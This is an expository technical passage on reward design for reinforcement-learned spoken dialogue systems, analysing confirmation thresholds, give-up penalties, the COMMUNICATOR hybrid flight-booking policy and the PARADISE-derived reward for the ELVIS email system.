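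No real callers took part. The researchers chose the caller's habits from their own experience of usability tests, and an algorithm computed the policy from that model of the caller. They used these rewards:

| Action | Reward | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Book the right trip | +10 | Complete the task |
| Book the wrong trip | −10 | Gather enough evidence before booking |
| Give up | −5 | Abandon hopeless calls rather than guess |
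| Confirm a city the caller has not yet mentioned | −3 | Ask before checking |
| Greet after the first turn | −100 | Never greet twice |
| Anything else | −1 | Keep the dialogue short |

Williams, Poupart and Young explain the order of these penalties in *Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Dialogue Management*, a shorter paper on the same system. They considered an inappropriate question, or even abandoning a hopeless call, less serious than selling someone the wrong ticket. The penalty for a late greeting effectively prohibits it, since no dialogue can earn back 100 points.

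The penalty of 3 was a later addition. In an early trial, the reward covered only success and speed, and the policy confirmed cities before asking for them. It would raise the destination with a question like "Are you going to A?" Williams and colleagues found that this was optimal under the reward. The system understood answers to confirmation questions relatively well, and with only three cities, two answers of "no" identify the third. With 100 cities, the same approach would take about 50 guesses on average. A real caller would have noticed at once that the system was confirming a city they had not mentioned, but the reward did not penalize this.

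The new penalty stopped the guessing, but it also made the policy sometimes ask for a city again when a confirmation would have been more natural. In one sample dialogue, the caller says "From A", and the system replies "Where are you leaving from again?"

The likely reason is that the system can't be sure what the caller has mentioned. If the probability that the caller has not yet named a departure city is u, confirming one loses 1 + 2u points on average, while asking again always loses 1. The designers penalized the unnatural act of confirming something the caller hadn't mentioned, but added no penalty for repeating a question, which can also be unnatural. A person who had just answered clearly would probably prefer "From A?" to the same question again, and Frampton and Lemon found that repetition frustrated real users.

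### When giving up is better than guessing

Giving up has its own price in this system, so it competes with booking a trip on weak evidence. Let b be the belief that the most likely trip is right, S the payment for a right booking, L the charge for a wrong one and G the charge for giving up. Booking brings bS − (1 − b)L on average, which is better than −G when

b > (L − G) / (S + L).

With the values in the table, the threshold is 5/20, or 25%. At the start of a call the belief is 17%, so a blind guess would have an average reward of −6.7 and giving up is better. Once the system is sure of one city, only two trips remain, and a guess between them has an average reward of 0, so giving up is no longer sensible.

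The relation between L and G matters more here than the size of either. If the penalty for giving up equaled the penalty for a wrong booking, the threshold would be zero, and the policy would always book some ticket rather than give up. If the penalties were 100 points for a wrong booking and still 5 for giving up, booking would be better than giving up only when the system's belief was at least 86%.

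A third option is to ask another question. Williams and colleagues tried error rates from zero to 65% per reply. Even at the highest rate, an answer provides a good deal of information, because their model spreads errors evenly over the 17 other replies a caller could give. At that rate, the recogniser returns the caller's actual reply 35% of the time and any particular wrong reply only about 4% of the time.

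A crude policy could ask for the destination once, then guess the departure city and book if the recogniser returns a destination, or give up if it doesn't. If the caller always answers in the form "to B", the recogniser returns a destination in 43% of calls and is right in 82% of those. Guessing the departure city halves the chance that both cities are right to 41%, so a booking brings −1.8 on average. Including the question, the policy averages about −4.6, slightly better than the −5 for giving up at once. A policy that asked more questions before deciding would do better still. On this simplified account, hanging up on the first turn was not optimal at any error rate the researchers tried.

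The comparison with handwritten policies also favours continuing over giving up early. One of these policies gave up as soon as it received an inconsistent or nonsensical reply. It did as well as the computed policy when there were no recognition errors, but had a lower return at every other error rate. Giving up loses 5 points and asking another question loses 1, so a single contradictory reply is a poor reason to give up.

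A real recogniser that mistakes "Boston" for "Austin" may well do so again when the caller repeats the name, whereas the same error rarely occurs twice in the simulation. Asking again is then less useful than it is in the model, and it makes sense to transfer the caller or give up sooner. Young and colleagues describe a similar condition, in which repetition strengthens the belief in what the user said as long as the correct interpretation keeps appearing among the recogniser's candidates.

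### The confirmation threshold

A similar comparison shows when a confirmation is worth a turn. Let b now be the belief that one value is right. S and L are again the reward for a right result and the penalty for a wrong one, c is the turn penalty, and k is the number of turns needed to repair an error. Assume that everything else in the booking is correct and, for now, that the caller's answer is reliable and the repair works.

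- Accepting the value brings bS − (1 − b)L.
- Confirming it brings bS + (1 − b)(S − kc) − c.

Confirming is better when (1 − b)(S + L − kc) > c. As long as S + L is larger than kc, this means

b < 1 − c / (S + L − kc).

Catching an error is worth S + L − kc, because the system gains S, avoids L and uses k turns for the repair. With k = 2, four sets of weights give the following thresholds.

| Success reward S | Error charge L | Turn penalty c | Confirm when belief is below |
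|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 94.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 99.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 50.0% |

The weights in the second row produce over-confirmation. The system checks a value even when it is 99% certain of it, so it confirms about 100 such values to catch one error. The weights in the third row produce the opposite fault, because the system accepts a departure city that has almost a one in three chance of being wrong. In the fourth row, it accepts any value with a more than 50% chance of being right. If the turn penalty rises to 6.7 with S still at 20, the threshold reaches zero, and the best policy never confirms anything.

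The same learner could produce all four behaviours without making a mistake. Whether a threshold is too high depends on the task. Williams and colleagues point out that accuracy is arguably more important in a financial transaction than in a weather enquiry. A threshold of 99.1% may suit a large bank transfer but would make a weather service tiresome to use.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so multiplying all three by ten changes nothing. If c is zero, as in NJFun, then under the formula the system should check every value that is less than certain. If the designer awards points for confirmed slots, and the award exceeds the turn penalty, checking a value increases the total reward even when the value is already certain.

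S and L enter the formula only as a sum. The booking system's +10 and −10 therefore give the same confirmation threshold, 94.4%, as the common scheme of 20 points for success and nothing for failure. The two schemes differ on giving up. Under the second, when an abandoned call also earns nothing, a system near the end of a bad call might as well book something at random.

The threshold is lower when the rest of the booking is uncertain. If the other values have a probability r of all being right, correcting this one saves the booking only with probability r, so r(S + L) replaces S + L in the formula. With r = 0.7 and the weights in the first row, the threshold falls from 94.4% to 91.7%, so the policy has slightly less reason to check each value when several are doubtful.

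### How recognition errors changed the policy

Two sample dialogues from Williams and colleagues fit this threshold. In both, the caller first says "I'd like to go to B", which the recogniser returns as "from B". The system asks for the destination and receives "To B", then asks for the departure city and receives "From A". Under the policy computed for a 10% error rate, the system then books the trip from A to B. Under the policy for a 30% error rate, it asks for the departure city once more and books only after receiving "From A" again.

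A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose the caller has two equally likely ways of answering each question, and the recogniser's errors are spread evenly over the other possible replies. After the three replies, the system's belief that the trip is from A to B is about 95% at the lower error rate and 83% at the higher one. The threshold of 94.4% lies between these figures. The system also used a discount factor of 0.95, which takes half a point off a reward of 10 for each turn of delay. Including the discount lowers the threshold to about 91%, which is still between the two figures.

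A designer can't know in advance how accurate the recogniser will be for each caller. The researchers therefore took policies computed for error rates of 15%, 35% and 55% and tested each at other rates, where none failed catastrophically.

A handwritten policy that confirmed both cities had the lowest return of all at every error rate, below two handwritten policies that confirmed nothing. When recognition is perfect and the caller names one city after the greeting, two confirmations reduce the return from about 7.1 to about 4.4.

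Under the threshold formula, checks should be worthwhile at high error rates, yet the policy still came last. Williams and colleagues attribute this to longer dialogues, whose penalty outweighed the gain in certainty. The formula underestimates that penalty because it assumes reliable answers, whereas the simulated recogniser misheard "yes" as often as it misheard a city. At a 30% error rate, a policy that repeats its question until the recogniser returns "yes" needs an average of 1.4 turns per check.

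The handwritten policy also discarded evidence, because it kept only one value for each slot and replaced it whenever the caller seemed to contradict it. The computed policy could combine replies and accept, for example, a value supported by two replies out of three. Some of its advantage therefore came from combining replies, and would have remained even if both policies had confirmed equally often.

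### Measuring the costs instead of choosing them

All these thresholds depend on numbers a designer picked. Paek and Horvitz had proposed in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* that grounding be treated as a decision under uncertainty, based on explicit estimates of the probability that communication has failed. In their 2003 version, the system chose the grounding action with the highest expected utility, and users supplied the utilities themselves through a graphical interface.

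In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) estimated the costs from recorded dialogues instead. Sixteen people used HIGGINS, a Swedish system that guided pedestrians through a virtual city. The system had no direct data on users' positions and had to infer them from remarks such as "I can see a mailbox". Skantze measured costs in syllables spoken by the user and the system together. The total number of syllables was the best predictor of user satisfaction in the data, accounting for 62% of its variation.

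After each remark, the system could accept the value silently (no confirmation), repeat it in passing (implicit confirmation, as in "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree?"), ask for clarification (explicit confirmation, as in "A red building?") or reject it, discarding what the recogniser returned.

Users often did not respond as the designers intended. When the system asked for clarification of a correct value, users failed to confirm it 33% of the time, and the system then discarded the value. When the system displayed a wrong value, they left it uncorrected 82% of the time. Skantze suggests that the system's intonation was partly to blame, and that people were not used to hearing such short fragments from a machine.

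These rates change the value of a check considerably. Suppose callers fail to confirm a correct value 33% of the time and each failure takes the usual two turns to repair. With 20 points for success and a penalty of 1 per turn, the formula's threshold falls from 94.4% to 91.1%. The effect on implicit confirmation is larger, because a check that users correct only 18% of the time has less than a fifth of the value of a reliable one. A turn penalty would not discourage implicit confirmation, because the check is part of the next question and adds no turn, although Skantze's measure does count the extra syllables.

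The cost of a misunderstanding also varied with what the system had misunderstood. Skantze estimated it for three examples. A mailbox rules out 78% of the user's possible positions, so a wrong one would often force the system to start locating the user again. A two-storey building rules out only 12%. A wrong destination, such as a cash machine the user never asked for, could send the user on a long walk. Skantze's cost formulas give these results, where the percentages are the probability that the recogniser was right:

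| | Mailbox | Two-storey building | Cash machine as destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a wrong value, in syllables | 76 | 11 | 262 |
| Cost of rejecting a right value, in syllables | 56 | 5 | 15 |
| Reject | below 11% | below 71% | below 47% |
| Ask for clarification | 11–76% | never | 47–96% |
| Display in passing | 76–83% | never | never |
| Accept silently | above 83% | above 71% | above 96% |

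Asking about the two-storey building is never worthwhile, because the question uses more syllables than the answer would save. Asking about the destination is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. With a handwritten rule that applied the same confidence thresholds to every value, the system would ask about the building too often or the destination too rarely.

A policy can learn some of these differences from an ordinary turn penalty if the simulated caller responds to misunderstandings by prolonging the dialogue. It can't learn about harm that occurs outside the dialogue. In the ticket-booking system, every wrong booking carries a 10-point penalty, whether it sends the caller to a neighbouring city or to the other end of the country. A designer would have to set different penalties for these errors.

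Measuring cost in syllables also leaves out annoyance unrelated to length. If an unnecessary check irritates a caller as much as one extra turn, its cost doubles from 1 to 2, and the threshold in the common scheme falls from 94.4% to 88.9%. Skantze's model does not account for how a second or third check of the same value differs from the first. Its estimates came from conversations in which HIGGINS used handwritten thresholds. Changing those thresholds would change how people responded and how long repairs took, so Skantze recommended re-estimating the costs after each change.

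## Flight booking with points for every confirmed slot

Skantze used recorded conversations to estimate the cost of single grounding decisions. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, used them to learn an entire dialogue policy for flight booking. They trained the policy only on calls that other systems had already handled, without any new interaction with real or simulated callers. Reinforcement learning alone did very badly at identifying good actions from these calls.

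### Eight systems and two scores

The calls came from COMMUNICATOR, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. For six months in 2001, AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon (CMU), the University of Colorado, IBM, Lucent, MIT and SRI each ran a travel-booking system on a toll-free number. In *DARPA Communicator*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues report that the callers were all frequent travellers. Some calls were to plan real trips and others to carry out assigned tasks, and the callers answered a questionnaire after each one.

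The 2001 recordings contain 1,683 dialogues, in which the systems used 74 different actions. Henderson and colleagues described each moment of a dialogue by 1,282 features, such as whether the destination was filled or which questions the system had already asked. These descriptions were so detailed that 61% of the systems' turns took place in a state that occurred only once. The learner therefore could not keep an average return for each state and action, so it gave each action one weight per feature and estimated the action's return by adding up the weights of the features present. What it learned in one state then carried over to other states that shared some features.

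The training reward subtracted one point for each system action and added the following at the end of the call:

| Part of the reward | Points |
|---|---|
| The task was actually complete | 100 |
| The user believed it was complete | 100 |
| It was easy to get the information | 0 to 36 |
| The system was easy to understand | 0 to 28 |
| The system behaved as expected | 0 to 32 |
| The user would use it regularly | 0 to 36 |

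The last four items come from the questionnaire, and their relative weights come from an earlier statistical analysis of users' ratings. Callers received a bonus for completing an itinerary, which may have led some of them to report success too readily.

Under this reward, a policy gains little by hanging up early. A completed call of 20 actions earns at least 180 points, even with the lowest ratings. Leaving the ratings aside, continuing for another 20 actions is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10%.

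Simulated callers don't fill in questionnaires, so the researchers needed a second score for testing:

score = 25 × slots filled + 25 × slots confirmed − system actions

The flight booking task has four slots: origin, destination, departure date and departure time. The maximum score is 197, which a system gets by asking for all four slots in one action, confirming all four in another and then offering a flight. Confirmation can therefore earn half of the slot points in the test, although the training reward gave no points for confirmation itself.

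### A policy that began at the end

Henderson and colleagues compared three policies. The pure reinforcement learning policy always took the action with the highest estimated return. The imitation policy ignored the reward and took the action that the eight systems were most likely to take in a similar state. The hybrid combined the two estimates. Each policy held 10,000 conversations with simulated users built from other parts of the recordings.

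| Policy | Total score | Filled slots | Confirmed slots | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 140.3 | 88.0 | 70.0 | −17.7 |
| Imitation | 138.3 | 89.2 | 69.1 | −20.0 |
| Pure reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 56.9 | 8.3 | −31.3 |

The pure reinforcement learning policy filled 2.3 of the four slots on average and confirmed one slot in every three calls. It tended to choose actions that belong at the end of a call near the start, and it kept asking for information the user had already given. A policy that chose actions at random scored −66, so the reinforcement learning policy had learned something, but it had not learned to hold a coherent conversation.

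Levin's air-travel system had also learned to start by saying goodbye, because a quick ending incurred a smaller penalty than a long failure. The policy here was not reducing its turn penalties, since it used about 31 actions per call, 50% more than the imitation policy.

Henderson and colleagues suggest that the eight systems took closing actions only in calls that were going relatively well. High returns therefore followed these actions, and the learner attributed to them the success that the earlier questions had produced. The data included no calls in which a system closed at the start, which would have corrected the estimate.

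For example, suppose there are only two features, one present in every state and one that appears once the system has offered a flight. The recorded systems closed only when both were present, and earned an average of 180 points from there. A learner that starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them gradually will give each feature half the credit, or 90 points. At the start of a call only the first feature is present, so the estimated return for closing is 90. If half of all calls succeed after 20 more actions, and success is worth 200, then asking for the destination has an estimated return of 0.5 × 200 − 20 = 80. So the policy closes, although doing so at that point would earn almost nothing.

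Levin's learner could try an immediate goodbye once and see how many points it lost. A learner that works only from recordings can't test actions that nobody took, so its mistaken estimates for them go uncorrected. This probably also explains the repeated questions, since a working system seldom asks for a city it has just heard clearly. The learner also takes the highest of 74 estimates, which favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Its predictions of the actual returns had a root mean squared error of 91 points, partly because calls are hard to predict. The one-point penalty for a needless question is very small compared with errors of that size.

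Even a correct estimate could produce a bad policy, because the recorded return after an action depends on what the original system did next. A sensible question in the middle of a call led to a booking because the original system followed it with other sensible questions. If the learned policy does something else after that question, the estimate no longer applies.

These problems came from the learning, and different reward weights would not have solved them. A larger turn penalty would have penalized redundant questions more heavily, but it would not have added any examples of systems asking them. The reward also ranked good and bad calls correctly, because a call that ends at once earns no completion points and, presumably, poor ratings. The imitation policy scored 138.3 using the same features, so they were good enough to represent a competent policy.

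### Imitation with a correction from the reward

The hybrid uses the estimated returns mainly to choose among actions that the original systems might have taken. Let

- Q be the estimated return of an action in the current state,
- m the estimated probability that one of the eight systems, picked at random, would take that action in this state,
- v the probability that the action leads to a state the recordings cover, and
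- u a default value for states they don't cover.

The expected return of the action is then vQ + (1 − v)u, which is the same as u + v(Q − u). The recordings cover only a tiny part of all possible states, so v is small and roughly proportional to m. The default u is the same for every action in a given state, and so is the factor that relates v to m. To rank the actions, it is enough to compare

m × (Q − u).

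In the two-feature example, suppose that half of the systems ask for the destination at the start of a call, and that the estimated probability of closing there is one in a thousand. With u at zero, asking scores 0.5 × 80 = 40 and closing scores 0.001 × 90 = 0.09, so the inflated estimate of 90 no longer gives closing the higher score.

The default u sets the balance between imitation and reward. For example, one action might have m = 0.4 and Q = 100, and another m = 0.3 and Q = 130. If u is −300, the first action scores higher, 160 to 129, because it is more common. The second scores higher when u is 80, 15 to 8, because it has the higher return.

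Henderson and colleagues tried two ways of setting u. The first was to use a fixed number. In a call that is going badly, every Q may be lower than that number, which makes all the products negative. The product closest to zero usually belongs to the rarest action, so the policy picks the kind of action the formula was meant to avoid. The second was to subtract a constant from the estimated return for ending the call immediately, which reflects how much the call has already achieved. At least one action in every state then has a Q above u. The second method generally did better in the tests, and the best constant was 10 points.

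With that setting, the hybrid chose a different action from the imitation policy about a quarter of the time. It scored 2.0 points more, a small but statistically significant gain (p < 0.001). It used 2.3 fewer actions per call and gained 0.9 points on confirmed slots, but lost 1.2 on filled slots. The reward therefore made calls slightly shorter, while nearly all the rest of the hybrid's performance came from imitation. The researchers compare the imitation policy to a vote among the eight systems, in which the majority overrules mistakes that only one system makes.

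An earlier version of the experiment further suggests that the problem lay in the learning rather than the weights. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila used 697 dialogues from four of the systems in their 2005 paper, *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*. Every increase in the influence of the reward lowered the score. Pure imitation scored 114.2, a hybrid that changed about one decision per dialogue scored 101.3, and one that changed five scored 96.0. The points for filled slots fell from 89.1 with pure imitation to 69.5 with the first hybrid, and the researchers suspected that the policy was ending calls before all the slots were full.

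Both versions used the same weights for completion and the questionnaire, although the earlier reward also deducted a point for each user action. The main change was in the data, which in the later version covered all eight systems and recorded more accurately which slots they had filled and confirmed. With better data, nearly the same reward went from harmful to slightly helpful.

### A handwritten rule for closing

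At first the hybrid never ended a call, which was the opposite of the pure reinforcement learning policy's fault. The recordings used one label for both greetings and goodbyes. The recorded systems said goodbye before ending a call, so the hybrid would end a call only after an action with this label. But the label was so strongly associated with the start of a call that the hybrid never chose that action at the end.

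Splitting the label in two might have solved this, but the researchers did not want to redesign features, so they added a rule. After the system offered a flight, the user could reply once before the call ended. A second rule ended any call after 100 combined actions by the system and user, and a third made the system stop and listen after ten actions in a row.

The first rule prevents endless calls but can end a call too early. A user who turns down the first flight is never offered a second. The rule also doesn't check whether someone who wants a return ticket has given a return date. Neither problem affects the test score, which covers only the four slots of the outward flight and not the user's reply to the offer. The same rule applied in 2005, so a policy that offered a flight too soon also ended the call too soon.

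The original systems had no such rule. They continued after the first offer and lost points for every further action. To make the comparison fairer, Henderson and colleagues also scored the recorded calls only up to the first offer. This raised the average score of the eight systems from 103.6 to 127.1. Nearly all of the increase came from the drop in the length penalty from 44.4 to 21.3.

The cut-off shrank the hybrid's lead over the average system from 36.7 points to 13.2. Almost two thirds of its apparent advantage had come from the handwritten rule, and the learned choices can account for at most the rest. BBN's system gained most from the cut-off, because it took an average of 40 actions after its first offer. Its score rose from 102.4 to 148.9, above the hybrid's 140.3. Some of those 40 actions presumably helped callers who wanted a different flight or a return leg, but they only lowered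 the system's score.

Henderson and colleagues attribute BBN's lead to its speech recogniser. It made no errors in 79% of utterances, against an average of 66%, while the simulated users behaved as if recognition were average, which could well explain a difference of 8.6 points. A poor recogniser could likewise explain why some of the other systems scored below the hybrid. Walker and colleagues found that the proportion of sentences with a recognition error ranged from 11% for men using one system to 42% for women using another. The average over all eight systems is therefore a better comparison for the hybrid than any single system.

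### What a confirmed slot was worth

In the test score, confirming all four slots in a single action earns a net 99 points, which is 100 for the slots minus one for the action. Confirming them one at a time takes four actions and still earns a net 96. Whether the system confirms the slots therefore affects the score much more than how many actions it takes to do so. Under the ticket-booking system's confirmation threshold, a check was worthwhile only if the value was doubtful enough, but here even checking a value that is already certain earns a net 24 points.

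The researchers gave extra points for confirmed slots because a confirmed value is more likely to be correct. They could not test correctness directly, because the simulated users produced only types of reply, such as "gives the destination", without naming a city. If the score represents the probability that a slot is correct, 25 extra points mean that confirmation doubles this probability. That is impossible for a value that is already more than 50% likely to be correct. If the recogniser gets a value right two times out of three, confirmation can raise the probability by at most half, which would justify no more than 12.5 extra points.

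25 points looks even more generous given how the researchers counted confirmations. The recordings did not include the systems' own records of which slots they had confirmed, so a program had to reconstruct them, using rules explained in *Automatic annotation of context and speech acts for dialogue corpora* (Georgila, Lemon and colleagues, 2009). If a system reads back the origin, the destination and the date in one question, a single "yes" confirms all three slots. If it says "traveling to Orlando" and then asks for the date, the destination counts as confirmed once the caller answers without objecting. But the lack of an objection is weak evidence that the destination is right, because people in Skantze's experiment seldom corrected a wrong value that the system repeated in passing.

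The table gives the eight systems' scores with and without the confirmation points. The last column comes from Georgila and colleagues' counts of dialogues whose records mark the flight booking as complete or show that the caller thought it was.

| System | Whole call | Whole call, no confirmation points | To first offer | To first offer, no confirmation points | Marked complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
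| SRI | 115.3 | 50.5 | 128.2 | 61.7 | 43% |
| MIT | 114.3 | 43.2 | 136.4 | 66.9 | 76% |
| Lucent | 110.3 | 36.1 | 138.5 | 59.1 | 60% |
| Colorado | 105.9 | 47.0 | 132.9 | 71.4 | 70% |
| BBN | 102.4 | 27.1 | 148.9 | 73.2 | 81% |
| AT&T | 94.0 | 38.7 | 109.1 | 53.6 | 48% |
| CMU | 92.1 | 24.0 | 123.8 | 58.7 | 80% |
| IBM | 77.0 | 61.8 | 86.4 | 71.2 | 69% |
| Average of all calls | 103.6 | 40.6 | 127.1 | 63.2 | 64% |
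| Hybrid | 140.3 | 70.3 | 140.3 | 70.3 | – |

IBM's system hardly ever confirmed anything. Over whole calls, it ranks last of the eight systems when confirmation points are counted and first when they are not. If the calls end at the first offer, it still ranks last with the points but third without them, slightly ahead of the hybrid.

The rank of IBM's system depends on how many extra points the researchers award for a confirmed slot. Over whole calls, it comes first if a slot earns less than about 5.7 points, fifth at 12.5, and last above about 17.9. Henderson and colleagues say that none of their conclusions depends on the exact scoring function. This is true of their main comparisons, since the hybrid beats pure reinforcement learning, imitation and the average system under either version of the function. The order of the individual systems does depend on the scoring, but they say their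 method is unsuitable for ranking them.

IBM's system scored low, but callers completed a booking in 69% of its dialogues, slightly above the average. SRI's system had the highest score over whole calls but the lowest completion rate, while CMU's had the second-lowest score and the second-highest completion rate. Completion rates are only a rough check on the scores, because they cover all kinds of trips, whereas the scores cover only simple flight bookings, and a low rate may partly reflect missing questionnaires. Still, if the score were a good substitute for task completion, the two would probably agree better.

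Errors in the reconstructed records also affect the rankings. In the 2005 version, SRI's system received no confirmation points and came last of four. With the improved records it received 64.9 and came first of eight, although its calls had taken place years before. Lucent's high ranking is doubtful because, when Georgila and colleagues checked six of its dialogues by hand, only half of the slots that the program had marked as confirmed were right, compared with about 90% for all the systems together.

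### The learned policy with real users

In 2006, Lemon and colleagues ran a tourist-guide trial in which users completed more tasks with a learned policy than with a handwritten one. The learned policy came from these flight-booking calls. *An ISU Dialogue System Exhibiting Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Policies* (Lemon, Georgila and colleagues, 2006) explains how the researchers transferred it. They treated the policy as a general method for filling up to four slots. When the policy selected the question about the destination city, the tourist guide asked for the type of food, the type of bar or the location of the hotel. The departure date and time stood for two other slots, such as price and location. They marked the fourth slot, the origin city, as already filled. The opening question, "How can I help you?", was not part of the learned policy.

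It is unclear how much reinforcement learning this policy contained. Henderson and colleagues describe it as the hybrid, and so do Lemon, Henderson and Georgila in *Machine Learning of Effective Dialogue Management Policies*, a poster about the project. But the report on the trial cites the 2005 experiment's finding that the learned policy scored 37% higher than the best original system. The version that got that score used only imitation, though the 2005 tables also labelled it "hybrid". If the trial used that version, it tested a blend of eight handwritten systems against a ninth, and the reward played no part in choosing the policy's actions.

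The trial also tested the confirmation points. The handwritten policy confirmed every value, explicitly if the recogniser's confidence was below 50% and implicitly otherwise. The learned policy confirmed less often, but the users, who all tried both policies, judged more of their tasks complete with it. Their satisfaction was about the same, at 2.67 out of 5 with the learned policy and 2.75 with the handwritten one.

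The learned policy could easily have lost this comparison under the flight-booking test score. It used 3.3 fewer turns per dialogue, which would have earned it about 3.3 points, but each unconfirmed slot would have lost it 25 points. Confirming one fewer slot per dialogue would have more than cancelled that gain. The researchers did not report how many slots each policy confirmed, so the result under that score is unknown.

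Henderson and colleagues nevertheless cite the trial as evidence that points for filled slots, confirmed slots and length correlate strongly with real task completion. Two policies are too few to establish a correlation, and the researchers had not yet run the handwritten one on the simulated flight bookings. The trial does show that a policy that scored highly in simulation could also work well for real people on a different task, with fewer confirmations than the handwritten policy.

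## Fitting the weights to users' ratings

The 25 points for a confirmed slot were the designers' guess at what a confirmation was worth. A designer can instead ask users to rate their calls, then work out statistically which features of a call go with a good rating. The questionnaire weights in the COMMUNICATOR reward came from this kind of analysis. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) derived a whole reward this way for ELVIS, a system that read people's email to them over the telephone.

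### From a questionnaire to a reward

The method is called PARADISE. Walker, Litman and colleagues introduced it in *PARADISE* (1997) as a way to evaluate and compare dialogue systems. To get a reward from it, a designer takes these steps:

1. Build a system that chooses at random among several sensible strategies, and have people use it for set tasks.
2. Ask each person to fill in a survey after every call, and add up the answers to get a satisfaction score.
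3. Record how well each call went in other respects, such as task completion, length and recognition errors.
4. Put all these measures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. Use linear regression to find the weighted sum of the measures that best predicts satisfaction, leaving out any measure that adds nothing significant.
6. Apply the resulting equation to each recorded call, and use the result as the reward at the end of that call.

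For ELVIS, 73 people made three calls each, or 219 in all. Each call had two tasks, such as finding out when and where a meeting with Kim would take place. The survey asked, among other things, whether ELVIS had understood the caller and whether the message was easy to find. Satisfaction could range from 8 to 40. The fitted equation was

satisfaction = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections.

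Completion is whether callers thought they had finished the task, and recognition is how much of what they said ELVIS understood. Interruptions and rejections are rates per utterance. A rejection is a turn in which ELVIS said it had not understood. The weights are comparable because the measures are on a common scale, and recognition counted twice as much as completion. The equation accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction.

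The equation gives dialogue length no weight. Walker measured elapsed time and the number of turns, but neither was a significant predictor once completion and recognition were in the equation. An earlier fit to 108 ELVIS calls, in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, 1998), gave elapsed time a weight of −0.15, compared with 0.21 for completion and 0.47 for recognition, but the weight for elapsed time was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

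Callers may still have cared about length. Calls with many recognition errors tend to be long, and a regression can't easily separate the effects of two measures that rise and fall together. Hajdinjak and Mihelič warn in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006) that when two predictors are highly correlated, small changes in the data can greatly change their weights. They recommend dropping one of any pair with a correlation above 0.7. A designer who drops length for this reason still gets a good prediction of ratings, but a policy trained on the equation is then not directly rewarded for keeping calls short.

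### Callers preferred the longer calls

The policy made three kinds of choice. The first was between a system-initiative strategy, in which ELVIS asked for one item at a time ("Select by sender, subject or in order of arrival?"), and a mixed-initiative strategy, in which it waited for a complete request, such as "Read me my messages from Kim". The policy also chose among three ways to summarise a folder and three ways to respond when several messages matched. These choices allowed about a million policies, and callers could finish the tasks with any of them.

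The learned policy took the initiative and, when several messages matched, listed them and began reading the first. Its summaries gave both sender and subject early in a call and only one of them later. Walker simplified the policy to give only one throughout, because the switch depended on tracking progress on the experimental tasks, which a system in everyday use could not do. Six new people then tried the policy in 18 calls.

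| Average per call | System-initiative, training | Mixed-initiative, training | All training calls | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Completion, as callers saw it | 87% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| System turns | 24.2 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 29.2 |
| Interruptions by the caller | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

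People were more satisfied with system-initiative calls than with mixed-initiative ones, although the system-initiative calls were three turns longer. They were most satisfied with the learned policy, whose calls were the longest. The common scheme of 20 points for success and minus one per turn would have reversed this ranking. It gives the mixed-initiative strategy −5.2, the system-initiative strategy −6.8 and the learned policy −10.4. A system that hung up after one turn would score −1, higher than all three. A designer would presumably have raised the success reward for such long calls, but the system-initiative strategy gains only seven percentage points in completion for its three extra turns, so the reward would have to exceed 43 points before that strategy scored higher than the mixed-initiative one.

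The rise in satisfaction from training to test was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but it is weak evidence for the fitted reward. Only six people rated the test calls, and using the system-initiative strategy in every call would be expected to produce a third of the 4.2-point rise. The equation predicts very little of the rise. Completion went up by nine percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation if each call counts as either complete or not. Multiplied by completion's weight of 0.27, that is 0.07 standard deviations of satisfaction. Scores between 8 and 40 can't have a standard deviation above 16, so this amounts to about one point at most. Recognition fell slightly and interruptions became more common, which both lower the prediction. Most of the rise therefore came from something outside the equation, or from the six raters being generous.

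### Correlates and causes

A regression weight can mislead because behaviour that is a sign of annoyance under one policy can be a convenience under another. In the training calls, for example, people who interrupted more were slightly less satisfied, so the equation gives interruptions a negative weight. Under the learned policy, interruptions rose from 18% to 30% of utterances, and satisfaction rose too. This is probably because ELVIS now started reading a message straight away, and callers could skip it by speaking over it. Walker notes that this strategy might have done worse in a system that callers could not interrupt.

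The positive weight on rejections looks stranger, since few callers can enjoy hearing that the system has not understood them. But the recognition score already accounts for rejections, so if two calls have equal scores, the one with more rejections probably had fewer misunderstandings. A caller may well prefer "I didn't understand you" to hearing the wrong message. The weight therefore makes sense as a description of the recorded calls, but using it to train a policy would reward the policy for rejecting remarks, unless the recognition score fell enough to cancel the gain. ELVIS could not increase its reward this way because its rejections followed a fixed rule.

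ELVIS could not exploit the weight on recognition by hanging up. The recognition score is an average over the call, so a call in which the caller says only "Susan", and the system hears it correctly, gets a perfect score. Compared with the average training call, hanging up then would lose about 0.64 through the failed task and gain 0.54 × 0.18 divided by the standard deviation of the recognition score. Leaving aside the two smaller terms, the gain is larger than the loss if that standard deviation is below about 0.15. The equation would then give a one-word call that achieved nothing a higher score than an average call. Walker does not report the standard deviation, so it is unclear whether this was true of ELVIS. The calls used to fit the equation could not have revealed the problem, because ELVIS never hung up on anyone in them.

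Walker checked whether the equation held for new calls by fitting it to 90% of the training data and testing it on the rest. It accounted for 38% of the variation in users' ratings of the held-out calls, as much as for the calls used in fitting. But the held-out calls came from the same system, which chose its actions at random. Training a policy on the equation favours calls that score highly, and these may be unlike most of the calls used to set the weights. Everyone in the study was a beginner, and Walker also cautions that the equation might change as people get used to the system.

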